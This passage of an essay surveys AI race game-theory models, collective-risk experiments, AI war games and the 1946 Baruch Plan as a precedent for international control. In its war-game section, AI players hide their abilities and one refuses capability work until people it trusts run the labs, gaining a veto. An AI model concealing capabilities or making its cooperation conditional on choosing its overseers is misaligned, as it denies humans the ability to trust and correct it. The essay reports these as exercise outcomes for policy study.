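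Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. A world authority could also reduce it by guaranteeing every state a share of the benefits. If this lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the risk would fall from 70% to 40% without any advance in engineering.

An authority could also punish the team that overtakes. Armstrong and colleagues don't include penalties, but they are easy to add. A penalty of *f* reduces the payoff from overtaking by *f*, so the leader can raise its safety level to (Δ + *f*)/*e*, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, a penalty of 0.2 would lower the risk from 70% to 50%. Complete safety would require a penalty of 0.7, or 70% of the value of winning.

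The same formula applies to technical work. Suppose research halves how much precautions slow a team down. To make up a gap of 0.3, the other team would have to give up 0.6 of its safety instead of 0.3, so the leader could maintain twice as much safety without being overtaken. With maximum enmity, the risk would fall from 70% to 40%, as it would if the authority halved enmity. Either measure alone would remove 30 percentage points of risk, but both together would remove all 70, so in this case they are complements.

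In the model, a single project with no rivals would always choose complete safety (*s* = 1), so the risk is zero. This is because the model assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts the delay, which means that somebody has already solved the alignment problem. The model therefore can't show that a world authority would make technical work unnecessary.

### The number of teams and what they know

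Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nobody knows in advance how far apart the teams will be in capability. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

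Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability and each team has less chance of winning if it is careful. This supports reducing the number of projects, even if the authority can't get it down to one. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

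More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether a shortcut would change the outcome. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams know everyone's capability, even two very strong teams will cut corners if their capabilities are close. But this openness can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

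An inspecting agency that published its findings could therefore make a race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, moving from private to public knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If the agency also arranged for states to share the benefits, and this reduced enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%. A treaty that provides for openness without easing the rivalry could well be worse than one that does both or neither.

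### How much luck there is in a race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states have capabilities, safety levels and enmity as before, but a higher score only makes victory more likely. The race's "decisiveness", *m*, determines how much more likely. If one state's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, it wins about 57% of the time when *m* = 1 and about 95% when *m* = 10.

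Decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small shortcut greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether openness helps. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. As *m* falls, luck matters more, which makes shortcuts less useful to states that know they are close to their rivals. These states quickly become more careful, while states that don't know their rivals' positions in the race change their behaviour more slowly.

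The paper compares this with the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more to speed up its work and became more willing to accept risks.

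Another example shows how secrecy can cause a race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik revealed that the competition was close and made the Americans hurry. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers chose one race for each combination of conditions. The model is also about accidents during development, whereas the main danger from the missiles was nuclear war.

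An authority that followed this advice would publish countries' capabilities while progress was still uncertain and keep them confidential near the end of the race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, so the authority might not know when to change its policy. Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by reporting only whether each country had followed the rules, not how far ahead it was.

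Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state is then less careful, because its precautions protect everyone but slow only that state. This gives an authority a reason to supervise every large project, including those unlikely to win.

### When safer technology increases the risk

A state may also gain by waiting until it understands a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is completely safe and always works.

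The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −*e* for losing, with *e* between 0 and 1. Both states therefore prefer losing to a disaster, as in the earlier models.

The most important result is that making a dangerous technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a state uses a cautious version with a 5% chance of disaster because it considers the powerful version, with a 20% chance, too dangerous. If researchers reduce the 20% to 15%, the state may switch to the powerful version, and the risk it takes rises from 5% to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. Further research that reduces the powerful version's risk to 3% would make the world safer than it was at the beginning.

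In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the cautious version has a 5% chance of disaster. If the most powerful version's chance of disaster is below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. If it is above about 20%, they can both hold back while one is behind, and use only the cautious version if that state catches up. A discovery that lowered the risk of disaster from each deployment of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk.

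Safety research can still help. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. The same applies to AI companies if they would build superintelligence whatever the danger. Partial progress on safety is harmful mainly when rivals are still holding back, because it can lead them to deploy too early. A world authority could prevent this by forbidding deployment until the technology was safe enough, which would make technical safety work more valuable.

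In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, finds that a larger lead can instead make the race more dangerous. A state with almost no chance of winning will wait, but one that is behind and still capable may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance more safely. But a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up, so narrowing the gap makes those races more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

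An authority that shares technology could therefore reduce the risk in one race and increase it in another. Reducing enmity is a safer aim because it never increases the risk in this model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines an agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under the right conditions, both sides gain more from keeping this agreement than from breaking it, so it can work without an outside body to enforce it.

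### When regulation helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever does better instead of working out the best strategy. It simulates a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers move at speed 1 and give up some of their earnings to take precautions. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s* but have a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything they have earned. Some developers start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Regulators may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round.

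When the final prize is close and very large, two thresholds determine the result. Two safe developers can each expect half of the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, which gives one threshold, *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, it earns a quarter of the prize on average by being safe and 3*s*(1 − *p*)/4 by being unsafe. Safe behaviour spreads through copying only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

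If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%:

| Chance of disaster | What developers do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | They become safe by themselves | Unnecessary |
| 33% to 78% | They become unsafe, although all would gain from being safe | Helpful |
| Below 33% | They become unsafe, and earn more on average | Harmful |

Han and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't regulate an AI race without knowing what kind of race it is. When the prize is far away, safe strategies do well more often, and in some conditions developers would earn more by taking greater risks.

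The last row of the table shouldn't guide policy on superintelligence. In that row, a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for finishing 50% faster, because the model measures welfare by the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues report that the results stay the same when the developers share the damage, but the model still leaves out other people's deaths. Including those deaths would make the range in which regulation helps much larger.

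The thresholds also don't depend on the chance of getting caught, because an unsafe developer that regulators find loses only one round's income, which is tiny compared with the prize. An inspecting agency that could only impose small fines would therefore achieve almost nothing in a short race. It would need to take away the prize, for example by shutting down the project. If the chance of disaster is 60% and the formula includes a separate chance of losing the prize, that second chance would have to exceed about 44% for safe behaviour to spread.

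### When rivals can stop

Fudenberg and Koh study how far two competing firms will develop a technology before they stop. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built.

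A firm has a reason to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the added risk. For example, it continues if another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. Competition makes the two firms go further than a monopolist might, but not indefinitely if they can observe each other's progress perfectly. They eventually reach a point where either would stop if its rival did. A firm that stops there knows that the other will notice immediately and stop too, so neither has to go further.

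The outcome is much worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If detection takes too long, both firms may continue forever, and a disaster is then certain. With faster detection both stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat too far. The expected excess is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection, so an authority that reduced the delay from a year to a month could prevent most of this excess.

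In another version of the model, the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh simplify this case by assuming that both firms would do best to stop immediately. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. If it is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

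At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can initially make things worse. When detection is slow, a firm may stop immediately because waiting for its rival is too dangerous. With somewhat faster detection, it becomes tempting to let the rival stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast detection makes stopping attractive again because the rival will respond almost at once. A moderately fast inspection system could therefore serve an authority worse than a slower one.

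This model also suggests that ending competition isn't enough to prevent excessive risk. A monopolist keeps going until its own gain no longer justifies the risk, counting only the profits it would lose in a disaster. A joint project run for profit or military advantage might still accept more danger than the public would.

Other recent models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if each expects its rival to launch a dangerous AI anyway. Both would suffer the same disaster whoever launched first, so their decision depends on the advantage of being first and not on the disaster's size. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries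 towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The models differ largely on whether one side's restraint can change what the other does, which reliable monitoring would help to make possible.

### What the models leave out

These models leave out the burden of enforcement. Han and colleagues assume that a developer automatically loses its income when regulators catch it. A penalty worth 70% of the value of winning might be feasible against a company, but imposing one on a nuclear-armed state could start a war. If the state doubts that anyone would take that risk, it will ignore the threat. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) writes that solving the incentive problem properly would require institutions that can check commitments, enforce them and resist capture by companies or bureaucrats. Where no such institutions exist, he thinks people should ask whether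 an arrangement improves on the present, rather than whether it guarantees success.

The models also leave out an authority with aims of its own. They represent an authority, if at all, as a change in the number of teams, the penalties or the available information. A real authority would have leaders who might want to keep the prize for themselves. If two factions inside a joint project each feared that the other would control the finished AI, they would have the same reasons to hurry as two separate teams. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's victory. People who expected the authority to become a permanent tyranny might feel that way.

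Finally, most players in these models know how dangerous their choices are. If they underestimated the danger, the risk could be higher. In the two-team example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%. If both teams believed that each shortcut was only half as dangerous as it really is, the team that is behind would think its AI had a 65% chance of working if it overtook the leader, when the true chance was about 30%. It would be willing to give up all its precautions to win. The leader would then have to reduce its own safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the true risk would rise to 70%.

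The teams would think the risk was only 35%. Inspectors could confirm exactly how many precautions each team had taken and still miss the mistake, because the mistake is about how well the precautions work. An authority would need better technical knowledge than the teams to correct it.

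## Laboratory experiments and war games

The models predict what people will do if they work out what is best for themselves. Experimenters can test these predictions by giving volunteers money that they will all lose if they don't cooperate. Most such experiments concern climate change and none included a world authority, but they examine things it would rely on, such as shared limits, promises and punishments. War games about AI are closer to the subject but much less controlled.

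### Avoiding a loss together

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group will reach a target when all its members suffer if it fails. Six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game.

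When everyone pays €2 a round, each player ends up with €20. When nobody pays, a player keeps €4 on average if the risk is 90%, €20 if it is 50% and €36 if it is 10%. Cooperation therefore leaves players with more money on average only in the 90% version. Even there, only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. That study repeated the 90% version and added sessions in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. As its title indicates, unequal wealth led to an unfair division of the effort.

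Groups seem to do better when they can make plans. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game at an Australian university, in which six players had $40 each and a shared target of $120. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. A group that missed the target was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Nine out of ten groups reached the target. The comparison with the earlier result is loose, because the two experiments were run years apart with different people.

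An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues review, isolates the effect of pledges better. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second group richer. When the players could choose for themselves, the rich ones still paid much less than the poor ones. Groups that could exchange pledges in the fourth and seventh rounds avoided the loss far more often, because the rich players promised to make up the difference and the poor ones believed them. An AI agreement might need similar pledges from the leading countries, since they have the most to give up and the others would need a reason to trust them.

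*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, but that genuine free riders were unaffected. It suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading skeptics. This is less reassuring for AI if a single skeptic with enough chips can cause the catastrophe.

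### When nobody knows the limit

In all these games, players knew exactly how much they had to do. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players don't know this. In the experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

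Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely. The students made proposals and pledges, then decided once how much to contribute. At the end, a computerised wheel picked the number for the groups that knew only the range.

Suppose a group has bought enough chips to be completely safe, and one student considers withholding an expensive chip, which costs €1. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, and the student also loses the chip's €0.05 payment. Contributing it is therefore worth €1.55 to the student, more than its price. If the range is 20 chips wide, withholding the chip adds only a 5% chance of the loss, so contributing it is worth €0.80 and the student does better by keeping the money, although the chip would still be worth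 €8 to the group. In general, with a range of *W* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which equals its price when *W* is about 15.8.

| Chips needed | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
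| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, while every group in the third row suffered it. When the range was narrow, the students mostly used their pledges to announce what they would do, but when it was wide, they used them to get others to contribute.

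In AI, the equivalent of the unknown number is the level of capability beyond which people can't control a system. If everybody knew that a particular training run would be fatal, each developer would have its own reason to stop before it. An authority might then only need to announce the threshold and show each developer that the others were respecting it. Because nobody knows the threshold, each developer can keep the gains from a step forward while the whole world shares the small added risk.

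Better science could narrow the range, and Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether narrowing it partway through the game would still help groups reach the target. Thirty of their groups started out knowing only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, ten groups received a vague warning that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten received a precise warning that it was between $108 and $132. Judged against $120, the middle of every range, 30% of groups succeeded without a warning, 40% with the vague warning and 70% with the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which came to just $22 per player.

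Tests for dangerous abilities could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but they would have to be very accurate. The vague warning was within 30% of the middle value and did little. Estimates of how much training compute would produce a dangerous system are far less accurate than that, and even an accurate one would soon go out of date. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, an exact estimate would be 10% too high after about five weeks.

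A larger loss makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the formula, doubling the loss to €30 would make cooperation stable for ranges up to about 32 chips wide, and a loss of €95 would be enough for the widest range in the experiment. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could therefore hold back even if it had little idea where the danger began. But it would also be giving up a prize worth much more than the price of a poker chip, and the result depends on the ratio of the loss to the prize. Barrett and Dannenberg report from earlier work that uncertainty about the size of the loss, unlike uncertainty about where it begins, doesn't affect cooperation. Leaders might not need to agree on whether the worst outcome is extinction, provided they all consider it very bad.

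Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that players need enforcement when the range is wide, and they point to the trade restrictions that support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An authority has to be more powerful when people know less about where the danger lies. Based on Barrett and Dannenberg's numbers, a fine that was certain to be imposed would make contributing worthwhile at just over €0.20 per missing chip when the range is 140 to 160, but it would have to exceed €0.80 when the range is 100 to 200.

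### Choosing to live under sanctions

States would have to accept this power before anyone could use it. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions. They divided 84 players into seven groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player joined one of two institutions and received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that institution's members. In one institution, members could then spend more tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

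With all 12 players in one institution, each contributed token returns about 0.13 tokens to the player who contributed it. A player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them therefore gains about 17. The other 11 players can cancel this gain by spending a total of just six tokens on punishment.

Many players initially preferred the institution without punishment, but over time they moved to the one with punishment (Giberson 2006). By the last round, 93% had done so. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The original result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories but was weaker in Oxford and Warsaw.

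| Last round | Players choosing sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Sanctions raised contributions everywhere, but they were not always worth their cost. Warsaw's players contributed almost as much as those in the original experiment and would have earned about 51 tokens each without punishment, but they earned about five fewer. Sanctions leave members best off when the threat is so credible that they rarely have to carry it out.

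This is the most encouraging laboratory result for an authority with power to punish, since nobody forced the players to join. But the experiment differs from the AI case in two ways. Each institution's members shared their project only among themselves, so outsiders got nothing from it and couldn't harm it. A country that refused to join an AI agreement would still benefit from the others' restraint, and could still build the system that kills everyone. The players could also compare the two institutions for 30 rounds and leave whichever they disliked. If states founded a joint AI project and banned all rivals, they would have no second institution to compare it with and might not be able to leave.

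The participants also punished each other as equals, and none held a special office. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a club whose members enforce its rules on each other, perhaps through trade sanctions, than for a central body with its own force.

### War games about AI

At least one experiment has simulated an AI race. In that 2026 study, people who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Most other attempts to put people in a simulated AI race are tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments or companies and a facilitator tells them the results of their decisions.

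Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running AI war games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game for four teams, which typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game lasts four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work". The team also made an online version but finds that people learn more in person.

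Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years came to think that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation. Players reached agreements between countries but had trouble making them last. These are the facilitators' impressions, and there was no comparison group. The facilitators also designed the exercise to simulate a race between states and companies, so its rules already contain much of what makes a race dangerous. The players themselves added the attempts to make agreements, which suggests that people in these roles at least look for a way out of the race.

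The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2040* scenario, runs exercises in which people also play the AI systems, and players' accounts show how much this can change a game. In one session, the American AI was aligned, but nobody else knew. It hid some of its abilities, which horrified the Western players because they took this as a sign of misalignment. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. An inspector would have faced the same difficulty, since concealment looked the same from outside whatever the motive.

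In another session, the American government took over an AI company while still racing China. The AI was willing to sabotage Chinese progress, but it refused to keep working on its own capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the laboratories. Neither country restrained the race, and the AI gained a veto over who ran the project. This is one version of the fear that an AI could take control of an authority from within.

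Some of these exercises have also included international agreements. One player described a session in which the American government led an international pause, similar to Plan A, the strong agreement for which Greenblatt estimated the risk. The scenario assumed a government far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected in reality. Such a session can show what might go wrong after an agreement, but it isn't evidence that states would sign one. Outcomes also depend on how individuals play. After a different game, a participant thought that China could have played more boldly and wanted to see whether it would do better by pressing for a deal early.

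### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run the largest programme. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario combines an acute crisis with a step towards much more powerful AI. Participants discuss what has happened, consider courses of action and recommend one to the president.

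Rich Girven reported that his team at RAND had run 52 of these exercises in a year, using nine scenarios. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry, and together they played for more than 1,400 hours. Since an exercise lasts two hours, this comes to an average of about 13 players per exercise. The number of simulations has since grown into the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

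RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* summarises four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that blames China may prepare to retaliate, while one that blames a rogue AI needs China's help to shut it down. If two governments reach different conclusions about the same attack, an agreement between them could collapse when they most need it.

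An inspecting agency could help here even without the power to punish. It could investigate an incident and give both governments the same account of it, provided they trusted its staff and it worked fast enough. The exercise shows that such a service would be valuable, but it doesn't test whether governments would believe the agency's findings.

In another scenario, AI helps people make biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities players proposed included monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, better early warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. One country could do most of this alone, although AI models and viruses both cross borders.

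All the players in RAND's exercises represent the American side. They can recommend negotiating with China, but nobody plays a Chinese government that might refuse, cheat or make a better offer. The exercises are therefore useful for finding out what American officials would need in a crisis, but they can't show how often rivals would agree.

### How far the results carry over

The laboratory players had little to lose. Those in the Australian experiment took home $20.15 on average, including $10 for attending, and the students in Magdeburg could not lose their own money. People may well be more careful when their lives are at stake, but the temptation to defect would also be greater. Heads of government also have expert advisers, years to negotiate, and voters or generals to satisfy. Nobody knows whether they would do better or worse than students, so a success rate of 80% or 30% in a laboratory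 does not predict a treaty's chances. The differences between versions of the same game are more reliable, especially since several experiments have found that cooperation collapsed as the limit became uncertain.

War games have more realistic roles than laboratory experiments but provide weaker evidence. People who volunteer to play through an AI catastrophe probably worry about AI more than the average government minister does, which could make agreement look too easy. The designers also decide how fast AI improves, whether inspectors catch cheats and whether anyone can solve alignment. Treaties will do well if the designers assume that inspectors always succeed, and will fail if they assume that a secret project can win in a month.

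Organisers could learn more by running the same war game with one rule changed, for example with and without an inspecting agency, and counting the agreements that lasted. To reliably detect a difference as large as 30% versus 70% in how often agreements last, they would have to play roughly 25 games of each version. That is about 50 games in total, slightly more than the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years.

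## Earlier attempts at world control of dangerous technology

In 1946, the United States offered to hand over its atomic bombs to an international body that would have owned nearly every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. This offer is the closest precedent for a world authority over AI, though similar ideas came earlier. Between the world wars, some people wanted to put military aircraft under international control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts that American international lawyers discussed a world air force in detail at a meeting in 1944. Enthusiasm had faded by the time the main Allied powers met at Dumbarton Oaks a few months later to plan the United Nations (UN).

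### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and negotiate joint control of it. Bohr didn't explain how such control would work. In March 1946, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants to the State Department set out a detailed plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

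The report concluded that inspection would not be enough. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosives for bombs, so if states ran them, inspectors would have to guess how each state intended to use the output. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself, including mining and refining the world's uranium, running reactors, and studying both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy. Any dangerous plant outside its control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

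States could still build power stations, using material that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could turn it into a bomb. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would suddenly be far ahead. Experts believed at the time that denaturing was possible, but it isn't, so the agreement would have depended partly on a technical mistake.

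President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan was tougher than the Acheson–Lilienthal report and friendlier to business. Private companies would do the mining and refining, the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including an atomic attack.

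Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, so a member that secretly built bombs could have prevented its own punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think this veto probably had no strategic value, because if the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which other countries could have made without a vote. The founders of an AI authority could likewise deny every country a veto and still be unable to coerce a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

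Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. A UN committee would check that states followed the agreement, but no international body would own the mines or plants. The proposal was much closer to a set of agreed rules than to a joint project with all rivals banned. It would have required the United States to disarm almost at once, which no American government would have accepted.

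In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The commission lasted until 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

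### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more competent negotiators could have saved the plan, because it faced so many obstacles. One was the order of the steps, since the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories at the beginning, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

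Two countries at different stages of AI development would have a similar problem. If the leader stopped training first, the other country could use the time to catch up. If the trailing country opened its data centres first, the leader would learn their location and capacity, and could then abandon the agreement. It would help if both could take each step together, but the steps would still be worth more to one country than to the other.

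Many American officials also saw little reason to give up the bomb. They thought it gave them influence over the Soviet Union and that their monopoly would last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. An American war plan nevertheless assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both high-grade uranium and the industry to use lower-grade uranium. A country that overestimates its lead in AI could likewise see no urgency in an agreement until its rival has caught up.

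Stalin was at least as reluctant. After August 1945 he was committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb project. By mid-1946, both governments valued the talks mainly as propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites another recent analysis that attributes the plan's failure to the Soviet belief that it would make American nuclear dominance permanent.

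Zaidi and Dafoe could imagine success only if circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating leaders had replaced him, or if the two countries had been equally strong. Their evidence is limited because it comes mostly from American sources, as historians know less about Soviet decisions, and because it concerns one episode that a single large shock might have changed.

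Some people also used the plan to argue for war. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often sympathised with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. Truman's government never adopted this policy. The public was tired of war, the military didn't know where the targets were, and the country had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. A government with better intelligence about its rival's data centres might be more tempted to make such a threat.

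More hopefully, influential people in the only nuclear-armed country seriously considered giving up their monopoly, and their government made a radical plan its official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a spectacular new technology arriving during a political crisis. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and a terrible war had made them willing to try new institutions. The dangers of AI are harder to see and more theoretical, so equally radical proposals may not get as far without a disaster first.

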